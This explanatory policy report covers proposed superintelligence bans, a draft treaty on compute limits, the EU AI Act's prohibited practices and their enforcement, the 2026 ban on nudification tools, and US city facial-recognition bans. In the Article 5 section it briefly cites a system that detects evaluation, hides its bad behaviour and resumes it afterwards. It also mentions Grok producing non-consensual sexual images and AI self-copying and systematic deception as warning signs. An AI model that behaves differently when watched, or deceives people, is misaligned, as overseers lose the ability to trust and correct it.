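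The bill would also create criminal offences, curb precursors to superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Sobel argued for it on grounds of sovereignty, comparing superintelligence to a rogue power stationed inside the country's data centres. He introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law because it gets little parliamentary time and usually lacks government support. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Capability bans may therefore spread from one parliament to another through a campaign group, without help from earlier use bans.

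The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's transparency law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would prohibit training runs as large as those for two models already released, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used roughly four and five times the limit, respectively.

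A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty by tracking AI chips. Nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips. The drafters also plan for export controls and sanctions. This resembles the system around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which international inspectors check what states do with nuclear material. The drafters also argue that societies strictly control the nuclear industry to prevent accidents hundreds of times less likely than the 10 percent chance of human extinction that many experts attribute to AI.

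The drafters concede that bans are usually not the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but argue that this one is justified because superintelligence is uniquely dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of an argument from precedent, because if superintelligence is an exception, the success of ordinary bans is weak evidence about it. Whether or not someone accepts the drafters' reasoning, an existing ban on social scoring would make little difference to whether they support the treaty.

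Their reasoning also shows that a pause on frontier AI depends more on other governments than a use ban does. A city that forbids its police to use facial recognition protects its residents even if the next city does nothing. The drafters estimate that an American pause on frontier AI would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An American–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. Casar acknowledged that some people in and outside the technology industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, and his bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Use bans that individual governments adopted for their own territory are not evidence that rivals would stop frontier AI development together.

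### The end-of-2026 deadline

In its main text, the campaign calls for an agreement to be in operation, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. In the FAQ, the organisers suggest more modest steps by the same date, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. They hoped that the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July would first produce a list of clear and verifiable red lines.

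As of December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign demanded. The closest equivalent to the joint statement is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched on 21 September with the support of 22 political leaders. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories want mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

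The leaders are thus at least discussing capabilities, unlike most governments on the FAQ's list of precedents. But their statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and opens no treaty negotiations. If a system crossed a threshold, governments would meet, but they would still have to decide whether to prohibit anything. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, although the campaigners had counted on France's G7 presidency as an opening. That same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

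Governments have also been slow to limit lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners have worked on for much longer. In November they extended talks on these weapons for two more years without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Three days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if countries meet his date, the framework will come almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and it need not include any bans. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it.

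## What the EU AI Act prohibits and how the bans have been enforced

The EU AI Act is the only item on the campaigners' list that is legally binding and prohibits specific AI practices. Article 5 has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* notes that the bans apply to every AI system in the EU, including those already on sale before that date. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

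In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed four bans, covering subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and live biometric identification by police. Legislators added four more and extended the social scoring ban to private companies. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now with an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights during that process.

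### Seven bans and their conditions

The first ban covers AI that manipulates or deceives people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, list four conditions that must all hold. Someone must market, deploy or use the system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must distort people's behaviour enough that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That behaviour must cause somebody significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud people could meet all four conditions. Ordinary persuasion does not, and a language model's accidental falsehoods usually don't either if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards.

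This ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it works partly like an outcome ban. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards, which may be illegal if the system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This example is probably the closest Article 5 comes to the Sanders–Casar bill, although the bill would prohibit a system merely for being able to deceive humans, without requiring likely harm.

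The second ban sets similar conditions for systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Makers of companion chatbots and apps with addictive designs probably have the most to lose from these two bans. In its first yearly review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission suggested that the bans may already cover the worst of these products and promised to monitor the others.

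Social scoring means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Act forbids it only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A welfare office that cut someone's benefits because of data from an unrelated part of their life could break this rule. An online shop may still give faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods. Ordinary credit scoring also remains legal, but the Act treats it as high-risk, so companies may sell these systems only if they meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

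The ban on crime prediction restricts police forces and the companies that supply them. It covers systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. They may also predict where crimes will happen, since the ban covers only predictions about individuals.

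The fifth ban forbids systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or CCTV footage. It resembles a capability ban more than the others do, because building the database is itself an offence, however it is later used. The ban outlaws the whole business model of companies that sell face searches over pictures copied from the web. It has little effect on frontier developers, because collecting photographs to train an image generator does not amount to building a recognition database.

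The Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, and even there it allows exceptions for medical or safety reasons. In shops and at borders, it allows the same software but regulates it as high-risk. Several respondents to a 2025 consultation wanted to extend the ban to migration, but the Commission saw no evidence yet that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people there.

The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use a person's face or other biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It allows the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including by police. The ban would hurt anyone who wanted to sort people by ethnicity or faith, but probably few established businesses in Europe depend on that.

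All seven bans apply to marketing a system and putting it into service as well as to using it. Article 5 therefore goes further than a ban on use, because a developer can break the law before any customer does. Developers of general-purpose systems also have to take feasible precautions against foreseeable prohibited uses. But the European Commission accepts that a developer whose system can recognise emotions may not know where customers use it. The developer does not have to remove the ability, and the Commission mainly expects it to rule out illegal uses in its terms and act on any misuse it learns of. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts it, the Act prohibits practices and not the technology itself.

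### Live identification by police

The eighth ban covers real-time remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a watch list. It applies only to law enforcement in publicly accessible places and, unlike the other seven, prohibits only using the systems. Companies can still sell them, and police forces can own them.

Police may use live identification under the exceptions in Article 5 only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. Without such a law, detectives may not scan the crowd at a railway station, even for a man suspected of murder.

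If there is such a law, the search must still serve one of the purposes in *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*. Police may look for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in offences, such as murder, that are listed in an annex to the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

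Police may use real-time biometric identification in public spaces only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, so they cannot scan a station to see who turns up. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency they may start without permission, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also notify two regulators of each use, and both regulators report to the Commission every year.

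These steps rule out permanent scanning of everyone who passes a camera, but police can still use live identification for the searches they would find easiest to defend in public. They can also run recognition software on recorded footage afterwards, which the ban doesn't cover, though the Act treats it as high-risk. The Act does not apply to national security, so an intelligence agency could scan the same station live without following any of these steps.

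Ireland and Denmark can also opt out of some of the bans. Ireland may decide not to apply the ban on live identification, and Denmark may decline to apply in full the bans on police use of biometrics and crime prediction, which rest on the EU's data protection powers. These opt-outs come from treaty protocols on justice and policing rather than from concessions made for AI.

Hungary resisted the ban early on. It passed a law allowing facial recognition to monitor Pride events, which legal experts say the Act prohibits, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. Article 5 would forbid this only if police matched the faces live, but live matching at Pride events does not seem to fit any of the permitted purposes. In September 2025, 31 digital-rights groups complained to the Commission that its lack of response was making other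 governments hesitate to apply the Act.

### What the whole list leaves out

Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. Many suppliers remain subject to the Act because of the word "exclusively". For example, a company that sells one recognition system to both the police and the intelligence services has to comply, although the intelligence services do not. The Act always applies to police work and to the activities of EU agencies such as Europol.

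A second exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The European Commission explains that developers may experiment with techniques that would count as illegal manipulation in a consumer product. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. For example, a town testing live facial recognition on volunteers at a street carnival would have to follow the normal rules or use one of the Act's special testing procedures.

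For frontier models, the research exclusion probably matters more than the military one. The Sanders–Casar bill and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would stop developers from building certain systems. Under the AI Act's bans, a developer can train and test a model with any ability, as long as it stays in the laboratory.

The limits of the research exclusion are less clear. The guidelines count in-house development as a way of putting a system into service, which the Future of Privacy Forum points out is hard to reconcile with the exclusion. On a broad reading, Article 5 could apply to a model that a company uses internally and never releases. Even then, the company would break the law only by engaging in a prohibited practice.

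The remaining exclusions are narrower. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users, unless their use is criminal. Releasing software under an open-source licence does not exempt developers from the bans.

### Enforcement since February 2025

The Commission published guidelines two days after the bans took effect, asking authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. Heavy penalties may therefore make it harder for regulators to extend an existing ban to a new danger.

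The Future of Privacy Forum writes that the bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025, while the European Commission gives 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect on the first date and its chapter on market surveillance, which contains the powers to investigate, on the second. In early 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the bans' first year, no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice. In May 2026, the Commission still reported a lack of practical experience with the bans.

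Despite the lack of cases, the Commission's review suggests that regulators would have had something to investigate. The Commission sorted 3,791 AI incidents that an OECD database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025, and selected around 30 percent for closer study. Roughly two thirds of those, about 750 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or looked similar enough to check. Some involved live biometric identification or emotion recognition at work. The database relies mostly on press reports from around the world, and most of the period came before the bans took effect, so the figures do not show how many illegal acts occurred in the EU.

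Many member states had no regulator to enforce the bans. The deadline for naming enforcement authorities was 2 August 2025, but only seven states had named theirs by that September, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone*. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) reported that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. Three of the eight appointments on an April copy of that list still awaited final adoption.

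Countries appointed regulators faster after that, although many of the appointments were provisional. In November, 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian report based on Politico's coverage, listed six countries with no regulator and ten with only a provisional decision. By 2 December, only Austria, Belgium and Croatia had no regulator, but eleven appointments were temporary, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which also relies on Politico. If these figures are right, 13 of the 27 countries had a permanent regulator 16 months after the deadline.

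The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* warns that the Commission can open infringement proceedings against a government that misses the deadline. Sergey Lagodinsky, a legislator who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked the Commission to do so. Germany suggested extending the deadline or holding off on proceedings, and Ireland supported the suggestion, according to comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission had sent letters to national capitals by December.

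Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a regulator, whether or not they are the victim. If a country has not appointed a regulator, complainants there have nowhere to take a case under the Act. Even a well-staffed regulator may be unable to fine the police, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. Fines on EU institutions are capped at €1.5 million. The bans on live identification and crime prediction mainly restrict public authorities, so the Act's largest fines may never apply to the bodies those bans target.

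How governments divide up enforcement also affects whether use bans leave behind institutions that could enforce a capability ban. Under a bill that Ireland published in February 2026, the central bank would enforce the bans in financial services, the Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion recognition at work, and the media and data protection regulators would handle others. National regulators can demand an AI provider's documents, data sets and source code, a power that would also be useful under a capability ban.

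Expertise in testing frontier models is more likely to develop in the AI Office, the part of the Commission with sole power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office has been able to run evaluations, order corrections and fine developers since 2 August 2026. If the EU ever bans a frontier capability, it will probably turn to the AI Office. The office's powers come from the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, so the EU could have created them without banning social scoring or anything else in Article 5.

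### How much the bans cost

Slides on the 2021 proposal in the files of the Council of the EU describe the bans as "deliberately narrow" to avoid hindering innovation. Later events suggest that industry did not find them very burdensome. Companies and politicians, including former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, called for delays to the Act. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The same amendments kept the eight bans in force and added one on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent.

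The Commission's 2025 consultation also suggests that Article 5 is not costing companies much money. Companies were the largest group among the organisations that responded, yet most respondents did not ask the Commission to drop any of the bans. This evidence is weak because the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. Still, companies losing a lot of money to Article 5 would probably have said so.

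The EU AI Act shows that a legislature covering 27 countries can define AI practices, ban them and set fines large enough to worry the biggest companies. It is much weaker evidence that lawmakers can ban frontier capabilities, because the EU would probably have passed most of these bans even if it could never have agreed to stop a frontier developer. The ban on face scraping is somewhat stronger evidence because it outlaws a whole line of business, though a small one.

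The exceptions for police and security services support the critics' case, because legislators gave way where a ban would have deprived powerful state bodies of something they valued. Enforcement could still strengthen the campaigners' case, for example if a regulator made a large company withdraw a profitable product or made a police force switch off its cameras.

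## How the EU adds a prohibited practice, and whether a frontier capability could be next

In July 2026 the EU extended the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 for the first time. The new ban covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and it has applied since 2 December. Its wording is closer to a capability test than the wording of any of the original eight bans, so it is the best available guide to whether the list could one day include a frontier capability.

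### The yearly review and the power to change the list

*Article 112*, the AI Act's review clause, requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need amending. The Commission reports its findings to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws.

The Commission can change the high-risk list itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can add a use only if it falls in one of eight areas, such as biometrics, and is at least as risky as those already listed.

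The Commission cannot amend the bans by delegated act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added the new ban, also updated the list of articles that the Commission can amend this way, but the list still does not include Article 5, which contains the bans. It does include Article 51, which sets the amount of training computation above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and is therefore subject to extra duties. The Commission can thus move a threshold for frontier models far more easily than it can add a ban, although lowering the threshold would only subject more models to those duties.

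A new ban has to go through the ordinary legislative procedure:

1. The Commission proposes a law. Parliament can ask for a proposal but cannot table one.
2. Parliament and the Council each decide what they want to change in it.
3. Their negotiators agree on a common text, with the Commission's help.
4. Parliament approves the text by a majority, and the Council by at least 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

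No single government can veto a ban under these rules. Parliament and the Council can also add a ban to a proposal the Commission made for other reasons, as they did in 2026.

The European Commission published its first review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The review set two conditions for recommending a new ban. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights while falling outside the current list of bans, and other EU laws must not fully cover it. When the Commission consulted governments in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. Just over a tenth of the 547 respondents to its public consultation proposed additional bans.

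One government suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. Of the suggestions the Commission describes, this is the closest to a ban on a frontier capability, although it would still depend on a system's intended purpose. The Commission thought that existing laws, including a directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risk, and it promised only to keep monitoring it. The Commission could respond the same way to a proposal to ban AI that helps people make biological weapons, since governments already prohibit the weapons.

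The only gap the Commission identified concerned sexual deepfakes. It concluded that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover the systems that make them, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. The next review is also due in 2026.

### How the nudification ban became law

By the time the Commission published that finding, the other institutions had almost finished writing the ban. The Commission had proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. The proposal contained no new prohibition, although several respondents to that summer's consultation had raised the problem of AI-generated nudes.

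Around the start of 2026, growing numbers of people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to alter or remove the clothes of real people in photographs. Entrevue (2026) reports that Grok contributed to millions of sexual images made without consent, including some of minors. One fake showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Ireland's data protection regulator opened a formal inquiry into X, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*.

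Spain proposed adding a ban to the omnibus. Few governments opposed the idea itself in the comments they sent in by late February, which are collected in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Belgium and Ireland supported it, though Belgium did not want it to delay the omnibus and Ireland asked for careful drafting. Slovenia also supported it but warned against duplicating existing laws. Finland objected to adding prohibited practices at all, arguing that this would complicate the negotiations and leave companies too little notice of the other changes.

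Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, initiated the ban in Parliament, according to UA.News. Sergey Lagodinsky, who had also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, was another of its architects. Michael McNamara and Arba Kokalari led Parliament's work on the file, TechCentral reports. The negotiating table *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that Parliament and the Council each entered negotiations with a version of the ban and had a draft agreement by 8 May. Parliament approved the result in June. The law is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

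The first addition to the list therefore resulted from a scandal and a bill that happened to be under negotiation, rather than from the yearly review. Adding a frontier capability would probably require both as well. The Act does create some opportunities to add one, since the Commission must evaluate the powers of its AI Office by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029, and it can propose amendments at any time.

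The existing list probably helped. Legislators could insert two points into Article 5 and rely on the fines and regulators already in the Act, so less than eight months passed between the Commission's proposal and the final law. This is fairly good evidence that one use ban can make the next one easier, but weaker evidence about bans on frontier capabilities, because hardly anyone defends nudification in public and Finland's objection was about timing.

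### The first day of enforcement

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation that UA.News cites. It was too early to judge the law, but few of these businesses seem to have feared it enough to leave in advance. Regulators will find it hard to enforce the ban against sites hosted outside the EU, which may include some of these.

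The Commission did act that day, though under another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps were available through their services and what they were doing about it, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It also published draft guidelines on the new ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

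If people widely flout the ban, legislators could in theory restrict the image models themselves, but the early demands in Brussels are for regulators to examine more of the companies involved. Eighty-one members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to investigate platforms, app stores and advertising services as well as AI providers, and the human rights organisation Witness wants regulators to look at payment services too. Better control of distribution would make nudification apps harder to find without limiting what anyone may build.

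### What Article 5(1a) tests

The new ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, made without the person's explicit consent. Under Article 5(1a), a user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider (a company that puts a system on the market or into service) can break it in two ways.

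The first is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The second has two parts. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" must make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome and to correct misuse. Put as a formula:

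Provider's breach = P or (F and not S)

Here P means that producing the prohibited output is the system's intended purpose, F that the output is foreseeable and reproducible, and S that the safeguards are adequate. A pure capability ban would have one condition, C, that the system can produce the output at all.

An app advertised for undressing people in photographs meets condition P. A general image editor that undresses people whenever a user asks, as Grok briefly did, meets condition F, and its provider breaks the law if the safeguards are inadequate. The same editor with effective safeguards is legal, as is a model that can make such images only after someone substantially rebuilds or retrains it, provided that making them was not its purpose. A capability ban would cover all four if it counted abilities that a user could add later.

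The Irish law firm William Fry sums up the rule in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026): "Capability alone does not engage the prohibition." The European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. Some of the ban's sponsors describe it more broadly. Lagodinsky told Entrevue that "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it", and McNamara spoke of stopping the images at source. In the red-lines campaigners' terms, the law is closer to a rule on behaviour.

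The ban is still stricter than most use bans, because a provider can break it without intending any harm and before any customer has made an illegal image. The Act mostly exempts personal use, so in practice the ban mainly affects the companies that supply the tools.

The preamble also sets a fairly high standard for safeguards. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The legislators' examples include refusal training, output filters and training-data cleaning. William Fry doubts that a provider could meet this standard with contract terms alone. A filter as easy to remove as the one in early versions of Stable Diffusion would probably fail too, since removing it is hardly a significant technical modification.

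If regulators came to regard every safeguard except cleaning the training data as too easy to defeat, providers would have to weaken the ability itself to sell their systems. Article 5(1a) could then work much like a capability ban on products, even though its text rejects such a ban.

### Whether the wording could cover biological weapons

A legislator could copy Article 5(1a) and replace the sexual images with output that gives "uplift" for biological weapons, meaning significant help beyond what a person could get without the system. The new ban would read much like the existing one, but regulators would find it far harder to apply.

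An inspector can test an image editor by entering a request several times and looking at the pictures. It is harder to test whether an answer about viruses would help someone make a weapon, because that depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they could find in a library. Measuring this would mean comparing people who have the system with similar people who do not, and no government would let the participants build a weapon. Evaluators would have to rely on substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks, and companies could dispute what those prove.

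The standard for safeguards would also need to change. Suppose a filter stops 99.9 percent of a million attempts, so that a thousand succeed. For fake nudes, this would be a huge improvement, though the thousand that got through would still harm people. But if even one successful attempt helped someone start an epidemic, the filter would have failed. Legislators could demand near-certainty instead, but a developer might then be able to comply only by removing the relevant knowledge from the model, which would also make it unavailable to vaccine researchers.

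A ban would therefore need some exemption for researchers. The new ban on child sexual abuse material has a small exemption, which lets police generate such material in investigations and testers generate it to check whether a system complies. An exemption for biologists would have to cover many more people, and somebody would have to decide which laboratories qualify.

The Act's distinction between AI systems and models also complicates a ban on a frontier capability. Article 5 applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. The Act treats the underlying model as a component and regulates it in a separate chapter. A developer that releases only a model could argue that it has not supplied a system. A ban on dangerous models would need to name models explicitly or be placed in the chapter on models.

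Even then, a ban with the same wording would let a company train a model that can design a pathogen and keep that model in-house, where a spy or a disloyal employee might copy it. This gap matters little for nudification tools, which harm nobody until someone uses them, but it matters much more for the most dangerous capabilities.

### The EU's existing powers over frontier models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models already addresses some risks from frontier capabilities. It defines systemic risk in terms of a model's "high-impact capabilities" and their foreseeable effects on public health, safety or society as a whole. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. Under Article 93, one of the enforcement provisions listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 112*, the AI Office can order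 corrections, including restricting a model's availability or recalling it.

The Commission's power to act against individual models is the nearest thing the EU has to a capability ban, and it does not depend on Article 5. If an evaluation raised serious concern that a model would help people make biological weapons, the Commission could try to remove it from the market without any new law. But no general rule forbids building a model with that capability. The Commission would judge that one model on the evidence, and it might accept better safeguards instead.

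Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to assess risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons, state in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. On paper, this covers development as well as release, so it applies earlier than Article 5(1a) does. The weakness is that each company proposes its own limits. The AI Office can question them, but the Code sets no common capability level at which every developer must stop.

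The Code could become a stronger limit if the AI Office insisted on similar thresholds from every company. That would be a less visible way to ban a capability than amending Article 5, and it would not need a vote in Parliament. It would also be easier to challenge in court, because legislators have never said that models above those thresholds are illegal.

These powers make a new prohibited practice less likely under the Commission's own conditions. The Commission would have to find a gap in other EU law, and the chapter on general-purpose models was written partly to close the gap for frontier capabilities. Parliament and the Council don't have to follow those conditions, but they would need a reason to think the existing powers had failed.

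The nudification ban may help somewhat with enforcement, however. The 2026 law gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems embedded in very large platforms. A case against Grok under the ban would therefore probably go to the same office that evaluates frontier models. Its staff would have to test whether safeguards hold up against determined users, a skill they would also need to enforce limits on biological uplift. This is a plausible way for a use ban to make a capability ban easier, though the office has not yet brought such a case.

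### Whether companies could get around the ban

In September 2025, before the EU had written Article 5(1a), a corporate lawyer writing online about AI safety warned against using Article 5 as the model for a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The bans in Article 5 are product-safety rules backed mainly by fines. She argued that big companies would treat them as they treat tax law, narrowly complying with the wording while defeating the purpose. Multinationals still manage to do perhaps 80 percent of what tax legislators meant to stop. A society can tolerate that with tax, but a ban meant to prevent human extinction has to work almost every time.

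She proposed prohibiting specific warning signs before any harm occurs, much as nuclear agreements track kilograms of plutonium. Her examples were an AI system's ability to copy itself autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Developers would be liable regardless of intent, and the penalties would have to be heavier than a fine that a company can write off.

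The new ban partly supports her argument. A company's lawyers can argue at length about what is "reasonable" or "adequate", and developing the capability remains legal. She is less convincing on fines. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion expects to earn €10 billion from an illegal product. The maximum fine of 7 percent would be €3.5 billion, so the company might prefer to pay. But paying the fine would not entitle it to continue. Regulators can also order a system off the market, the AI Office can impose daily penalties until a company obeys, and member states may add criminal penalties.

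Several people who replied to her doubted that precise rules were the answer. One, who works in Tokyo, said that the Japanese tax authority deliberately keeps its limits vague and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. Another said that the American ban on assault weapons specified features that had little to do with how deadly a gun was. He thought a ban on superintelligence would work only if the leaders of the United States and China feared superintelligence enough to forbid any new method of building it, listed or not. A third wanted to prohibit every system unless its developer could prove that it could not become an AGI. Someone objected that, by the same reasoning, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon.

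The Japanese approach would be hard to adopt in the EU. The Commission has told regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The legislators defended the nudification ban as a justified restriction on free expression and business partly because it is "closely tailored", and a vague ban on dangerous AI would be much harder to defend that way. The EU would need a precise ban, which for biological uplift means agreeing on a test and a pass mark.

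## City bans on facial recognition: spread, evasion and repeal

The EU has extended its list of bans only once, so it offers little evidence on whether existing bans lead to more. American cities are a better test, because more than 20 of them adopted broadly similar bans on facial recognition between 2019 and 2021. San Francisco passed the first, by a vote of 10 to 1.

### What San Francisco prohibited

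In *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), the San Francisco Board of Supervisors made it illegal for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information it produces. The ban covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify a person by their face, so police may not use face recognition on live or recorded footage. The EU rule covers only live identification.

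The ordinance binds almost every city official, board and commission, including the police, but not companies or state or federal agencies. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt their investigations by certifying in writing that they need a particular tool. They must also explain how the law would obstruct their work, unless they declare that giving the explanation would obstruct it too.

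Other surveillance tools, such as licence plate readers, remain legal if the board approves a policy for them. In an emergency, departments may use an unapproved tool for up to seven days. The face recognition ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so the emergency rule probably does not allow face recognition.

Departments' reports on their own surveillance tools and yearly audits by the city's controller are meant to reveal breaches. A department that receives a match it did not ask for must log it. People can also sue the city, but only for a court order or declaration, and only after giving it 30 days to fix the problem. In December 2024 the supervisors made the reports due every two years instead of every year, but required departments to include complaints about face recognition results (*Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments*, 2024). Most of this oversight depends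 on what departments choose to record, so auditors would have little to find if a detective phoned a friend in another police force and asked them to run a search.

Because the ordinance prohibited departments from having the technology, it worked like a capability ban on the city's own equipment. About six months later, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to relax that prohibition. *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) lets departments keep and buy products with built-in face recognition, such as phones that unlock when they detect their owner's face, as long as the departments need the product for something else, cannot remove the function and do not use it. Frontier models also combine many abilities in one product, so legislators who wanted to ban one dangerous ability would meet the same problem on a larger scale.

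### Portland's rule for businesses

Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020, when its council unanimously passed one ordinance for city bureaus and another for private businesses, according to the City of Portland. The second, *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, bars companies from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. It exempts uses required by other laws, people unlocking their own phones and work devices, and automatic face detection in social media apps. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. The city therefore needs no inspectors, but customers have to find out that a shop is matching their faces before they can sue.

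Businesses opposed the rule. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reports that Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000, and that the Portland Business Alliance asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. The final text exempts none of them. Portland's rule is therefore better evidence than San Francisco's that a legislature can pass an AI ban against commercial opposition. But $12,000 is trivial for Amazon, and the rule still let companies develop face recognition in Portland and sell it elsewhere.

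Baltimore's council also restricted private use of facial recognition in 2021, according to Campus Safety's *Campuses, Law Enforcement Reckon with Facial Recognition Bans*. Most other cities restricted only their own agencies.

### How the bans spread

About 18 cities had bans on facial recognition by the end of 2020 and five more followed in 2021, Biometric Update reported in *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. This contradicted the prediction of one sceptic, who said before San Francisco's vote that he would be surprised if the idea succeeded in many other cities, as reported in CFJC Today's *Public safety, civil rights groups battle over face ID tech*.

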